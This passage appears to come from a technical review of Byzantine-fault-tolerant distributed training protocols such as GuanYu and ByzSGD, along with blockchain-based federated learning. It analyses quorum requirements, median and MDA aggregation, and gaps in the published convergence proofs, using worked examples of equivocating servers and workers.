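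*LiFeChain* (2025) stays closer to PBFT, with a fixed group of servers. The primary limits the size of each worker's model, ranks the models by a score and averages the best ones. The other servers check the result and vote. According to the published pseudocode, each stage requires more than $\lceil 2s/3 \rceil$ messages from the $s$ servers. If there are four servers, all four must respond, so one silent server could block every update, whereas PBFT would need only three.

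*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) weights votes by reputation. The result of a training round needs 67% of the total weight to pass, and a protocol change needs 90%. High thresholds make bad changes harder to pass, but they also let a minority block good ones. Participants with just over 10% of the weight can stop a protocol change by not voting. The paper proves that conflicting updates cannot both pass while the weights are fixed and the Byzantine weight is small enough. It acknowledges that its rule for updating reputations does not by itself guarantee progress.

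In *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026), a system for detecting objects in traffic, roadside computers each combine the updates they receive and then agree on a hash of the result, while the full model stays outside the blockchain. The paper states that a simple majority of matching hashes is enough, which would let the system tolerate almost half of the roadside computers being Byzantine. But a majority count alone cannot ensure that tolerance. Suppose two honest computers have different models because they received different updates. A third, Byzantine computer can send each honest computer a hash that matches that computer's model. Both then see two matching hashes out of three and finalise different models. To prevent this, the computers would have to agree on the updates before combining them, or exchange proof of what the third one sent.

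A blockchain's overhead depends on how much work it does. In *DFL*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging models directly on a blockchain is inefficient because blockchains are slow and have little computing power. Their own design relies on "partial consensus", and its blockchain uses less than 5% of the hardware resources. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) recommends adding a blockchain only for needs, such as auditing or payments, that simpler methods cannot meet. A small, fixed group of servers can run PBFT without a blockchain, and can delete old messages once enough servers have confirmed a later state.

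### Approximate agreement

ByzSGD replaces exact agreement with a requirement close to approximate agreement, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In the simplest version, each honest machine $i$ starts with a number $x_i$ and must eventually output a number $y_i$. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, all honest machines $i$ and $j$ must satisfy

$$|y_i - y_j| \leq \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{k\ \text{honest}} x_k \;\leq\; y_i \;\leq\; \max_{k\ \text{honest}} x_k.$$

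The outputs must be close together and lie within the range of the honest inputs. Either condition alone is trivial to meet. Machines can agree perfectly by always outputting 0, whatever their inputs, or stay in range by outputting their own inputs, which may be far apart.

Suppose three honest servers start with 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the tolerance is 0.05. They are allowed to finish with 1.10, 1.12 and 1.14. They are not allowed to all finish with 0.9, even though they would then agree exactly, because 0.9 is below all three starting values and a Byzantine server could have caused it. Unlike consensus, approximate agreement has deterministic solutions on an asynchronous network, and in this sense it is the easier problem.

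A model is a vector, and the coordinate-wise median meets the range condition in each coordinate separately. The median need not lie between the honest models as whole vectors. For example, if two honest servers send (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a Byzantine server sends (0, 1), the median is (0, 1), which is not on the line between the honest models. However, the median cannot be far from the honest models if they are close together.

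The servers have to keep bringing their models back into approximate agreement throughout training, because each new gradient moves the models and can separate them again.

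## GuanYu: medians in both directions at every step

GuanYu, the earliest protocol in this line of work, brings the honest servers' models back together at every step. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Guirguis and Rouault presented it in May 2019 in *SGD: Decentralized Byzantine Resilience* as the first algorithm they knew of to handle both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. Six months later, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis still knew of no other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues then revised the May preprint into their ByzSGD paper, replacing the title, protocol and proof.

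### The three exchanges in a step

GuanYu keeps the two exchanges of single-server training, models out to the workers and gradients back, and adds a third among the servers. In each exchange, the recipients combine the first messages to arrive:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_t^{(j)} &= \mathrm{Median}\big(\text{first } q_{ps} \text{ models to reach worker } j\big)\\
\bar\theta_t^{(i)} &= \theta_t^{(i)} - \eta_t\,\mathrm{MultiKrum}\big(\text{first } q_w \text{ gradients to reach server } i\big)\\
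\theta_{t+1}^{(i)} &= \mathrm{Median}\big(\text{first } q_{ps} \text{ updated models to reach server } i\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Worker $j$ takes the coordinate-wise median $x_t^{(j)}$ of the models it received, computes its gradient at that point, and sends the gradient to every server. Server $i$ combines the gradients with Multi-Krum and updates its own model to $\bar\theta_t^{(i)}$. It then exchanges updated models with the other servers and replaces its own with the median.

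In the *Garfield* library, the server's part of this takes only a few lines of code. The multi-server training loop collects $n_w - f_w$ gradients, combines them and updates the model. It then collects $n_{ps} - f_{ps}$ updated models, combines them and overwrites the server's model with the result.

The median at the workers protects honest workers from false models. A gradient that an honest worker computes at a false model is as useless to the servers as a malicious one. Suppose there are six servers, one of them Byzantine, and 18 workers, five of them Byzantine. If each worker downloaded the model from a randomly chosen server, the Byzantine server would send a false model to about two of the 13 honest workers at each step. The servers would then receive about seven bad gradients, but their aggregation rule tolerates only five.

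Multi-Krum protects the servers from bad gradients, as it would with a single server. The coordinate-wise median could also do this, but Multi-Krum averages several gradients, which removes more noise. *Garfield* credits it with faster convergence than the median.

Of the three exchanges, only the one among the servers limits drift. When workers take the median of the servers' models, the servers' own copies do not change, and different quorums of gradients can push those copies further apart. With 18 workers and a quorum of 13, two honest servers may have only three honest gradients in common. Each server's other ten gradients are five honest ones that the other server did not use and five Byzantine ones, which may differ between the two servers.

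### How many machines GuanYu needs

GuanYu has the same requirements for servers and for workers:

$$n \geq 3f+3, \qquad 2f+3 \leq q \leq n-f.$$

The upper limit on the quorum is the usual one for an asynchronous network. For gradients, the lower limit comes from Multi-Krum, which needs at least $2f+3$ inputs. The designers tested GuanYu with the smallest numbers of machines that these conditions allow:

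| | Servers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines ($n$) | 6 | 18 |
| Byzantine machines tolerated ($f$) | 1 | 5 |
| Smallest permitted quorum ($2f+3$) | 5 | 13 |
| Largest permitted quorum ($n-f$) | 5 | 13 |
| Honest messages in a quorum, at worst | 4 | 8 |

The quorums must therefore be exactly five servers and 13 workers. A server must count its own model among the five, because only four others will arrive if the Byzantine server stays silent. With a seventh server, the quorum could be five or six, so the designer could choose whether to wait longer for a sixth model.

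The paper's main claim is that GuanYu tolerates one-third Byzantine servers and one-third Byzantine workers, the most any protocol can tolerate on an asynchronous network. Small systems tolerate well under a third because of the constant term in $3f+3$. In the tested case, the limits are 17% of the servers and 28% of the workers. Even with 102 machines of one kind, the limit is 33, or 32%.

Multi-Krum's requirement makes sense in the tested case. With 13 gradients and $f=5$, it scores each gradient by its distances to its six nearest neighbours. For an honest gradient, there are at least seven other honest gradients that could be among those six. For a Byzantine gradient, there are at most four other Byzantine gradients, so at least two of its six neighbours must be honest. Five colluding workers therefore have to send vectors fairly close to some honest gradients to get a low score, even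 if their own vectors are nearly identical.

For models, the median alone would need only $2f+1$ inputs, but the larger quorum gives some extra protection. Suppose the model has one parameter and the five honest servers hold 5.00, 5.02, 5.04, 5.06 and 5.08. A worker receives the four lowest values and one from the Byzantine server. The median is 5.04 if the Byzantine value is 1,000 and 5.02 if it is −1,000, so the Byzantine server can only move the median between the two middle honest values the worker received. With a quorum of three, a worker might receive only 5.00 and 5.08 from honest servers, and the Byzantine server could then make the median either of those values.

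These quorums all have an honest majority, but some methods can tolerate Byzantine workers without requiring one in every round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, which provably converges even if the server samples only one worker in a round and that worker is Byzantine. However, this method has a single server, so it does not remove the need for an honest majority among servers.

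### The assumption that honest models line up

GuanYu's convergence proof depends on the final median bringing the honest servers' models closer together. To prove that it does, the designers assumed that after enough training steps, the honest models lie roughly along one line in the space of all possible models.

An example with two parameters shows why this helps. Suppose three honest servers hold (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30). These models lie on a line, so the servers fall in the same order on both parameters, and the median is the middle server's model, (2, 20). Now suppose they hold (1, 20), (2, 30) and (3, 10). The median is again (2, 20), but no server holds this model, because the servers' order differs between the two parameters.

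If the models lie along a line, the servers at its two ends are the furthest apart in every parameter, so messages that pull them closer together in one parameter tend to do so in all of them. Otherwise, messages that bring the servers together in one parameter may leave them apart in another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later acknowledged that the greatest distance between honest models does not shrink steadily under the median.

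The evidence for the assumption comes from the designers' own training runs, in which the differences between the honest servers' models pointed in nearly the same direction. This makes the assumption plausible for those runs, but they involved one kind of task and only a handful of servers.

The bigger problem is that the adversary can influence whether the alignment assumption holds, because alignment results from training and Byzantine workers take part in it. Byzantine machines cannot affect other assumptions in the proof, such as i.i.d. data and a Lipschitz continuous gradient. Suppose three honest servers hold the same model, (0, 0), and the Byzantine workers send each of them different gradients. If this shifts one server to (0.1, 0) and another to (0, 0.1) while the third stays at (0, 0), the three models form a triangle, so they are not aligned. An attacker who knows the proof has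 a reason to try this, and measurements taken under other attacks cannot rule it out.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, three of GuanYu's four designers, soon criticised its related assumption that the distance between honest servers' models is limited, writing that this "cannot be fulfilled in some cases". ByzSGD's proof dropped the alignment assumption by measuring the spread of the models separately for each parameter.

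### What the experiment showed

The designers built GuanYu on TensorFlow and trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They tested it against attacks in which Byzantine workers sent corrupted gradients, and Byzantine servers sent corrupted models or sent different models to different workers. Ordinary TensorFlow failed to learn when a single machine was Byzantine. GuanYu converged despite the attacks, but it took longer than TensorFlow does when every machine is honest.

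TensorFlow is a weak baseline for this test because it averages gradients and has no protection against a Byzantine server, so it was certain to fail. The comparison also cannot show which of GuanYu's three exchanges accounts for its robustness. Removing one exchange at a time would have tested this directly, especially with Byzantine workers that send each server a different gradient. The exchange among servers is meant to contain the drift this causes.

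Corrupted models are also a fairly easy test for the median. In the one-parameter example above, a false value of 1,000 had the same effect as 6 would have had, because only the side it falls on matters. A corrupted model falls on an arbitrary side in each parameter, so its effects largely cancel out. A deliberate attacker would choose, for each parameter, the side that increases the loss. If the two middle honest values differ by just 0.0001 in each of 1.75 million parameters, the attacker can move a worker's model by a total distance of about 0.13. Random corruption does not test whether that is enough to harm training, which depends on the loss.

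GuanYu's experiment did not use two stronger attacks on gradients that already existed, *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, which had appeared in February and March 2019 and both defeated Krum. When El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis tested their next protocol in November, they described dropped messages and reversed gradients as simple misbehaviour that robust aggregation rules were known to tolerate, and used *A Little Is Enough* instead. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* cites the same two attacks as evidence that a robust aggregation rule is not sufficient for provable robustness.

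Another reason for caution is that Krum's guarantee tolerates very little noise in the honest gradients. By the formula in *Garfield*, with 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, the noise may be at most 8% as large as the true gradient. But a GuanYu server combines only 13 gradients, which lowers the limit to about 5%.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues later measured the noise over the first 100 steps of training in their own setup. Even with 256 images per batch, the largest size they tried, the noise exceeded Multi-Krum's limit. They concluded that Multi-Krum, though widely used, did not seem to offer any practical guarantee, at least for their model and dataset. This is consistent with GuanYu's success in the experiment, because training can succeed without the guarantee and crude attacks do not exploit the noise.

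El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis also ran GuanYu as a baseline for their own protocol, with 20 workers, five servers and no attacks. Its final accuracy was about 5% lower than TensorFlow's, which they attributed to robust aggregation. The five servers were meant to tolerate one Byzantine server, although GuanYu's original condition requires six servers for that. Because there were no attacks, the run measures the accuracy lost to GuanYu's protection but doesn't test whether the protection works.

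GuanYu can also use a different aggregation rule for the gradients. *Garfield* recommends Bulyan for models with millions of parameters, which would include a network the size of GuanYu's, when the adversary is strong. Bulyan repeatedly applies a rule such as Multi-Krum to select a set of gradients, and then, in each coordinate, averages the selected values closest to their median. This makes it harder to hide a large change in a single parameter, but it requires at least $4f+3$ gradients. On an asynchronous network, a system with 18 workers can then tolerate three Byzantine ones instead of five, and *Garfield* used these numbers in its experiments. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* can also succeed against Bulyan.

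## Why repeated medians keep the honest servers together

GuanYu's proof assumed that the honest servers' models align, but Byzantine workers can influence whether they do. ByzSGD's proof does not need this assumption. In the 2020 revision, El-Mhamdi and colleagues choose a measure of spread that never grows, and must sometimes shrink, when honest servers take the coordinate-wise median of each other's models. Gradients push the models apart again, but by less as the learning rate falls. Below, $n$, $f$ and $q$ refer to servers unless they have a subscript.

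### Measuring spread one parameter at a time

The obvious measure of spread is the Euclidean diameter, the straight-line distance between the two honest models that are furthest apart. It doesn't work here because taking medians can increase it. Suppose there are six servers, one of them Byzantine, and the quorum is four. The five honest servers hold these models, which have four parameters:

| Server | Model |
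|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| D | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| E | (1, 1, 0, 1) |

The most distant pairs, such as A and C, are $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ apart. Server A now takes the median of its own model, B's, C's and a false model (0, 0, 0, 0) from the Byzantine server. Each parameter has three zeros among its four values, so A ends up with (0, 0, 0, 0). Server D takes the median of its own model, C's, E's and a false model (1, 1, 1, 1), and ends up with (1, 1, 1, 1). A and D are now 2 apart, farther than any two honest models were before.

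The individual parameters did not spread out, however. Each one ranged from 0 to 1 before the exchange and still does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the highest and lowest honest value of each parameter, and add up the gaps:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \Big( \max_{j\ \text{honest}} \theta^{(j)}[i] \;-\; \min_{j\ \text{honest}} \theta^{(j)}[i] \Big)$$

Here $\theta^{(j)}[i]$ is the value of parameter $i$ on server $j$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 4 before and after the exchange. The Euclidean diameter is never larger than $\Delta$, so if $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, the distances between the models do too. But $\Delta$ can be far larger than the diameter. Two models that differ by 0.001 in each of 1.75 million parameters have a Euclidean distance of only about 1.3, but their $\Delta$ is 1,750.

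### Why a median cannot widen the gap

The honest servers' values for a single parameter range from some $a$ to some $b$. A quorum of at least $2f+1$ has an honest majority, so its median lies between two honest values, and therefore between $a$ and $b$. The same is true when workers combine the servers' models.

So every honest server's new value lies between $a$ and $b$, whichever messages it received and whatever the Byzantine servers sent. The gap cannot grow in any parameter, so $\Delta$ cannot grow either.

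### When a median narrows the gap

The next step in the proof is to find a case where the gap must shrink. The midpoint $m = (a+b)/2$ divides the range in two, and at least half of the honest servers are on one side, say the upper one. Suppose every server happens to receive honest models only from the upper side, along with at most $f$ Byzantine ones. A server in the lower half then has only one low honest value in its quorum, its own.

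ByzSGD's quorum is at least $2f+2$. Even if $f$ Byzantine values lie below all the honest ones, the median is at least the average of the two lowest honest values. One of these may be as low as $a$, but the other is at least $m$, so the median is at least $(a+m)/2$, a quarter of the way up the range. No server ends up above $b$, so the new gap is at most 3/4 of the old one.

The extra honest server can change the median. With $f=1$ and a quorum of three, a server that holds 0 might receive 1 from an honest server and −5 from the Byzantine one. The median of these three values is 0, so the server does not move. If it waits for a fourth value, from another honest server, and that is also 1, the median is 0.5.

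Call the full list of which honest models reach which honest servers a delivery pattern. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every possible pattern has at least probability $\rho > 0$. A pattern that narrows the gap therefore occurs with at least this probability, and the other patterns do not widen it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{new gap}] \;\leq\; \rho\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{gap} + (1-\rho)\,\text{gap} \;=\; \Big(1-\frac{\rho}{4}\Big)\,\text{gap}$$

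Summing over the parameters gives the same factor for $\Delta$. The result holds even if the Byzantine servers choose their messages after seeing the delivery pattern.

Suppose servers A and B hold the value 0 for some parameter, while C, D and E hold 1. Server F is Byzantine, and the quorum is again four models, including the server's own. The table compares two delivery patterns.

| Server and its value | Pattern 1: receives | New value | Pattern 2: receives | New value |
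|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | C, D, F | 0.5 to 1 | B, C, F | 0 if F sends 0 |
| B: 0 | C, E, F | 0.5 to 1 | A, D, F | 0 if F sends 0 |
| C: 1 | D, E, F | 1 | A, D, F | 1 if F sends 1 |
| D: 1 | C, E, F | 1 | B, E, F | 1 if F sends 1 |
| E: 1 | C, D, F | 1 | B, C, F | 1 if F sends 1 |

In the first pattern, the gap falls from 1 to at most 0.5, whatever F sends. It falls further than the proof guarantees because the upper values are all at the top of the range instead of near the midpoint. In the second pattern, F equivocates by sending 0 to A and B and 1 to the others, and nothing changes.

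### Adding the gradient step

Between medians, the servers apply gradients, which can increase the spread. The proof limits this increase in four steps:

1. Each worker computes its gradient at the median of the models it received, so the honest workers' models are no more spread out than the servers'. By Lipschitz continuity, the true gradients at these models are at most $l\Delta$ apart.
2. Sampling noise adds at most $2(n_w-f_w)\sigma$ to the expected distance between honest gradients, where $\sigma$ is a limit on the average size of the noise in one gradient.
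3. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two honest gradients. The group of gradients that MDA averages always includes an honest one and has a diameter of at most $D$, so the result is within $D$ of an honest gradient. The results on two honest servers are therefore at most $3D$ apart.
4. Each server multiplies its result by the learning rate $\eta$. The proof allows the gap in each of the $d$ parameters to grow by the full $3\eta D$.

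Together with the median, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}] \;\leq\; \Big(1 + 3d\eta_t l - \frac{\rho}{4}\Big)\Delta_t \;+\; 6d\eta_t (n_w-f_w)\sigma.$$

The term $3d\eta_t l$ describes feedback. When the servers' models are further apart, workers compute gradients that differ more, and these gradients drive the models further apart. The last term is the effect of noise, which separates the servers even if they start with identical models.

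Both terms are proportional to the learning rate, but the contraction $\rho/4$ does not depend on it. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the spread follows $\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta-0.1)\Delta_t + \eta$, where the median removes a tenth of the spread at every step.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | What happens to the spread |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | grows without limit |
| 0.05 | settles at 1 |
| 0.01 | settles at 0.11 |
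| 0.001 | settles at 0.01 |

With a small enough learning rate, the spread settles at a level roughly proportional to that rate. ByzSGD's proof requires the learning rate to fall towards zero during training, so this level also falls towards zero. The spread may grow at first, but the learning rate eventually becomes small enough that the median shrinks the spread more than the updates widen it.

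The inequality assumes that the servers exchange models after every gradient step, as in GuanYu. ByzSGD's servers do so much less often, so each median has to undo the growth from many steps.

### How small the learning rate has to be

"Eventually" can be a very long time. The bound guarantees contraction only when $3d\eta l < \rho/4$, or

$$\eta l < \frac{\rho}{12d}.$$

With six servers, one of them Byzantine, and a quorum of four, each honest server receives either two or three of the other four honest models. That allows $6+4=10$ combinations per server and $10^5$ delivery patterns for the five honest servers together. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the least likely pattern has probability at most $10^{-5}$. Even without gradients, the guaranteed factor is therefore no better than 0.9999975 per exchange, and halving the spread could take about 277,000 exchanges.

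For the main model in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments, which has about 1.75 million parameters, the condition requires $\eta l$ to be below about $5\times10^{-13}$. The experiments' settings imply an initial $\eta l$ of about 0.001, roughly two billion times that limit. If the learning rate fell in proportion to $1/t$, the guarantee would start to apply after about two billion steps, but the published convergence plots cover only about 1,400 steps.

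These figures are calculated from the bound, not from measured drift, and the bound is very loose in two places. First, the proof relies on a single favourable pattern when there are many. With six servers, the less populated side of the midpoint has at most two honest servers. If it has two, seven of the ten combinations for each of them put it at least a quarter of the way across the range. For each of the three servers on the other side, nine of the ten do. That gives $7^2 \times 9^3 = 35{,}721$ favourable patterns out of 100,000. If the smaller side has only one server, every pattern is favourable. If all patterns were equally likely, each exchange would therefore multiply the expected gap by at most 0.911, and eight exchanges would be enough to halve it.

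Second, the proof lets every parameter's gap grow by the full distance between two servers' combined gradients, although that distance is spread across all the parameters. With five honest servers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality reduces the $d$ in the bound to $\sqrt{10d}$, about 4,200.

| Version of the bound | Largest permitted $\eta l$ | Factor below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with $\rho = 10^{-5}$ | $4.7\times10^{-13}$ | 2 billion |
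| Counting all favourable patterns, if equally likely | $1.7\times10^{-8}$ | 59,000 |
| Also replacing $d$ with $\sqrt{10d}$ | $7.1\times10^{-6}$ | 140 |

Even the improved bound would not cover the researchers' initial learning rate. The proof explains why the servers come together in the long run, but only experiments can show whether they stay close during a training run of normal length.

### The assumption about message delivery

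The assumption that every delivery pattern has a positive probability is an assumption about communication delays, yet El-Mhamdi and colleagues present ByzSGD as the first algorithm to tolerate Byzantine workers and servers without assumptions about these delays or the relative speeds of machines.

An attacker who controls the order in which messages arrive can violate it by repeating the second pattern in the table above. A and B then stay at 0 while C, D and E stay at 1, however many medians they take. The attacker can delay the messages left out of each quorum without destroying any. Each honest server still receives a model from the other group in every exchange, so the network is never split, and ByzSGD's separate assumption that no split lasts forever does not prevent this attack. Analyses of asynchronous networks usually give the adversary this much control over timing.

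Ordinary delays could have a similar effect. If A and B are in one data centre and C, D and E are in another, each server will usually receive models from its own data centre first. The delivery patterns that bring the two groups together might still occur, but so rarely that the guaranteed contraction is negligible.

A Byzantine server can also violate the assumption without controlling the network. It does not have to wait for gradients before making up a model, so it can send its message early enough to be in every quorum. Patterns in which some honest server receives only honest models then never occur, and $\rho$ is zero. A small change to the proof fixes this, because the proof requires only favourable patterns to occur, not every pattern. With six servers, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ patterns in which the Byzantine server reaches everyone, and at least 1,125 of them cut the gap to 3/4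 or less.

Adding servers weakens the published guarantee, because the same total probability is divided among more patterns. Five servers with one Byzantine server and a quorum of four have 256 patterns, while eleven servers with three Byzantine servers and a quorum of eight have about $2.8\times10^{14}$.

Some later designs for training without a server get contraction without relying on random delivery. They use deterministic algorithms for approximate agreement, which work under any order of delivery.

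### How many servers the proof needs

ByzSGD's stated requirement is $n \geq 3f+2$, with a quorum between $2f+2$ and $n-f$. In the 2020 revision, however, the proof of contraction sets a much lower ceiling for the quorum, $(n-f)/2$ rounded down. Since the quorum must still be at least $2f+2$, this would require

$$\frac{n-f}{2} \geq 2f+2 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n \geq 5f+4.$$

Tolerating one Byzantine server would then take nine servers instead of five. The researchers used at most six in their main experiments.

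The proof would still work with a higher upper limit. Its favourable pattern requires $q-f$ honest servers on one side of the midpoint. With the smallest quorum, that is $f+2$ servers, and the larger side always has at least that many if $n \geq 3f+3$.

A slightly different pattern closes the remaining gap of one server. Suppose there are five servers, one of them Byzantine, and the honest ones hold 0, 0, 1 and 1. The published argument needs three servers with the same value, and here each value has only two. But each server that holds 1 can receive one 1 and one 0 from the other honest servers, and each server that holds 0 can receive both 1s. Every honest server then has 0, 1 and 1 plus a Byzantine value, so its median is at least 0.5. This works for any $f$ and any quorum from $2f+2$ to $n-f$, so the low ceiling is an error in the argument and not a reason to use more servers.

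In the 2022 journal version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues still require $n > 3f+1$, which is the same as $n \geq 3f+2$. They call this "asymptotically optimal", whereas the 2020 revision called it optimal. The new wording is more accurate because the general limit for an asynchronous network is $n \geq 3f+1$, which is one server fewer, and that difference matters less as the system grows.

### A limit that the assumptions rule out

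A more serious problem concerns the main theorem, which states that the gradient of the loss at every honest server shrinks to zero. Among the conditions for this theorem in the 2020 revision is a lower limit on the length of the same gradient:

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_t^{(j)})\| \;\geq\; 9(n_w-f_w)\sigma + \frac{C d\, l^2}{\rho}$$

Here $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side is positive and does not shrink during training, so a gradient that always satisfies this condition cannot approach zero, and the assumptions therefore contradict the conclusion.

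The condition comes from the last part of the proof, which has to show that each server moves downhill on average. In each step, a server moves by its gradient update plus the shift caused by the median. By the proof, this combined movement has a downhill component if the gradient is longer than the right-hand side of the condition. Below that length, noise and the differences between servers could outweigh the gradient.

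A smaller learning rate does not remove this obstacle. It brings the servers closer together, so the median shifts each server less, but it also shrinks the gradient update in the same proportion, so the shift can remain just as large relative to the update. This is why the proof shows that the honest servers approach each other, but not that they approach a point where the loss is flat.

Without the contradictory condition, the argument supports only the weaker result that the servers make progress on average as long as their gradients are longer than the limit. The proof does not guarantee further progress once a gradient is shorter. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their theorem for a single server similarly.

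ByzSGD's proof may guarantee nothing over a large region. With 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, the noise term alone is $9 \times 13 = 117$ times $\sigma$, so the guarantee requires noise below 0.9% of the gradient's length, while MDA's own condition allows about 130%. Where El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured noise above Multi-Krum's limit, it was also above MDA's limit for five Byzantine workers. In that setup, the proof would not have guaranteed progress even at the start of training.

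## ByzSGD: letting the servers drift and pulling them back

GuanYu's servers exchange models after every update, even though one update barely moves the models apart. ByzSGD's servers exchange them only once every $T$ steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the steps in between the scatter phase, because the honest servers' models spread out, and they call the exchange that brings the models back together the gather phase. The benefit depends on how large $T$ can be before the drift becomes dangerous.

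### The protocol

The honest servers generate the same initial model from a shared random seed. Each step then works as follows:

```
Worker, at step t:
    wait for models from q_ps servers
    x = coordinate-wise median of these models
    g = gradient estimate at x, from a new mini-batch
    send g to every server

Server, at step t:
    send own model to every worker
    wait for gradients from q_w workers
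    model = model - learning_rate * MDA(gradients)
    if t is a multiple of T:                  (gather phase)
        send model to every other server
        wait for q_ps models, counting own
        model = coordinate-wise median of these models
```

In the experiments $T$ was 333, so the servers gathered after steps 0, 333, 666, 999 and 1,332. That is five exchanges in a run of 1,400 steps, whereas GuanYu would make 1,400.

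ByzSGD also replaces Multi-Krum with MDA, which can work with two fewer gradients. The protocol requires

$$\begin{aligned}
n_w &\geq 3f_w+1, & 2f_w+1 &\leq q_w \leq n_w-f_w,\\
n_{ps} &\geq 3f_{ps}+2, & 2f_{ps}+2 &\leq q_{ps} \leq n_{ps}-f_{ps}.
\end{aligned}$$

Tolerating five Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server therefore takes 16 workers and five servers, compared with 18 and six in GuanYu. Each server waits for gradients from 11 of the 16 workers. MDA then compares all 462 possible groups of six and averages the group whose gradients are closest together.

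The workers' medians protect against false models at every step, as in GuanYu. But between gather phases, nothing pulls a stray server back. Suppose one honest server holds 5.2 for some parameter while the others hold 5.0. The workers' medians are close to 5.0, so the workers compute their gradients there, not at the stray server's model. If the combined gradient lowers the parameter by 0.1, the stray server moves to 5.1 and the others to 4.9. The gap of 0.2 remains until the next gather phase.

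### Why the honest servers drift

Honest servers drift apart when message delays give them different quorums, or when Byzantine workers equivocate by sending them different gradients. Each of these gradients has to be close enough to the honest ones for MDA to select it.

Suppose there are four workers, one of them Byzantine, and the model has one parameter. Each server waits for three gradients, then uses MDA to average the two closest to each other. The honest workers send 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, but the 1.5 is delayed. The Byzantine worker sends 0.1 to one server and 2.9 to the other.

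| | Gradients received | Closest pair | MDA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server | 0.1, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Second server | 1.0, 2.0, 2.9 | 2.0 and 2.9 | 2.45 |

The results are 1.9 apart, although no two honest gradients differ by more than 1.0. If the Byzantine worker had sent the first server a more extreme value, such as −1, the attack would have failed because MDA would have averaged the two honest gradients instead.

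Let $D$ be the honest spread, the largest distance between any two honest gradients. The contraction proof relies on the fact that MDA's results on two honest servers are at most $3D$ apart, because each lies within $D$ of an honest gradient. A closer count gives a smaller factor. At most $f_w$ of the $q_w-f_w$ averaged gradients are Byzantine, so they can shift the result by at most $f_w/(q_w-f_w)$ times $D$ on each server. The two results then differ by at most

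$$\Big(1+\frac{2f_w}{q_w-f_w}\Big)D.$$

This is $2D$ in the example, and the attack nearly reached it. With five Byzantine workers and a quorum of 13, it is $2.25D$. The factor approaches three only when $f_w$ is large and the quorum is as small as the protocol allows.

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) adapts MDA's selection step to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of vectors. The $3D$ limit still applies because this point, like the average, is never further from any member of the group than the group's diameter.

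### How long the servers can work apart

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive the limit on $T$ by adding up these differences over a scatter phase. Two honest servers, $x$ and $z$, start with the same model. If $D_t$ is the honest spread at step $t$, then after $\tau$ steps

$$\big\|\theta_\tau^{(x)}-\theta_\tau^{(z)}\big\| \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} 3\eta_t D_t \;\leq\; 3\eta_1\, l\, K\, \tau.$$

The second inequality relies on two facts and an assumption. The learning rate never exceeds its initial value $\eta_1$, and Lipschitz continuity limits the distance between two gradients to $l$ times the distance between the models at which workers computed them. The assumption is that no two honest models are more than $K$ apart. The right-hand side stays within $K$ as long as

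$$T \leq \frac{1}{3\eta_1 l}.$$

This derivation leaves out sampling noise. Lipschitz continuity applies to true gradients, but honest workers send estimates from different mini-batches, and these estimates differ even if all the workers use the same model. Without noise, servers that started with identical models would never separate, because all honest gradients would be equal and MDA would return that gradient on every server. With noise, an equivocating worker can make identical models start to differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues include the noise in their proof of contraction.

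Adding the noise changes what the limit means. Let $N$ be the largest distance between honest gradients that noise alone causes, and let $s_t$ be the greatest distance between honest models. If the workers' medians are no further apart than the servers' models, and the learning rate stays constant at $\eta_1$, then

$$s_{t+1} \;\leq\; (1+3\eta_1 l)\,s_t + 3\eta_1 N.$$

If the models start out identical, $s$ can reach about $1.7N/l$ after $1/(3\eta_1 l)$ steps. The honest gradients may then be up to 2.7 times as far apart as noise alone would make them. After twice as many steps the factor is 7.4, and after three times as many it is 20. The worst case grows exponentially but smoothly, with no abrupt change at the limit.

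El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the limit a safety bound and write that a longer scatter phase would break MDA's condition on the noise in honest gradients. But that condition depends on the size of the noise, the length of the true gradient and the number of Byzantine workers, and none of these appears in the formula for $T$. Even a short scatter phase could violate the condition if the noise is already close to what MDA can tolerate, while a longer phase might do no harm if the noise is very small. The contraction proof assumes a median after every update, and extending it to a median every $T$ steps would require a learning rate roughly $T$ times smaller.

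The formula is also hard to apply because the designer chooses the learning rate but not the Lipschitz constant $l$, which depends on the model and the data. The value $T=333$ matches $\eta_1=0.001$ and $l=1$, since $1/0.003\approx 333$. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues report neither number, and a learning rate of 0.01 with $l=0.1$ would give the same result. They write that $l$ can be arbitrarily large, but the scatter phase must then be short. With a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 33 steps if $l=10$ and less than one step if $l$ is above 333.

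### Accuracy without an attack

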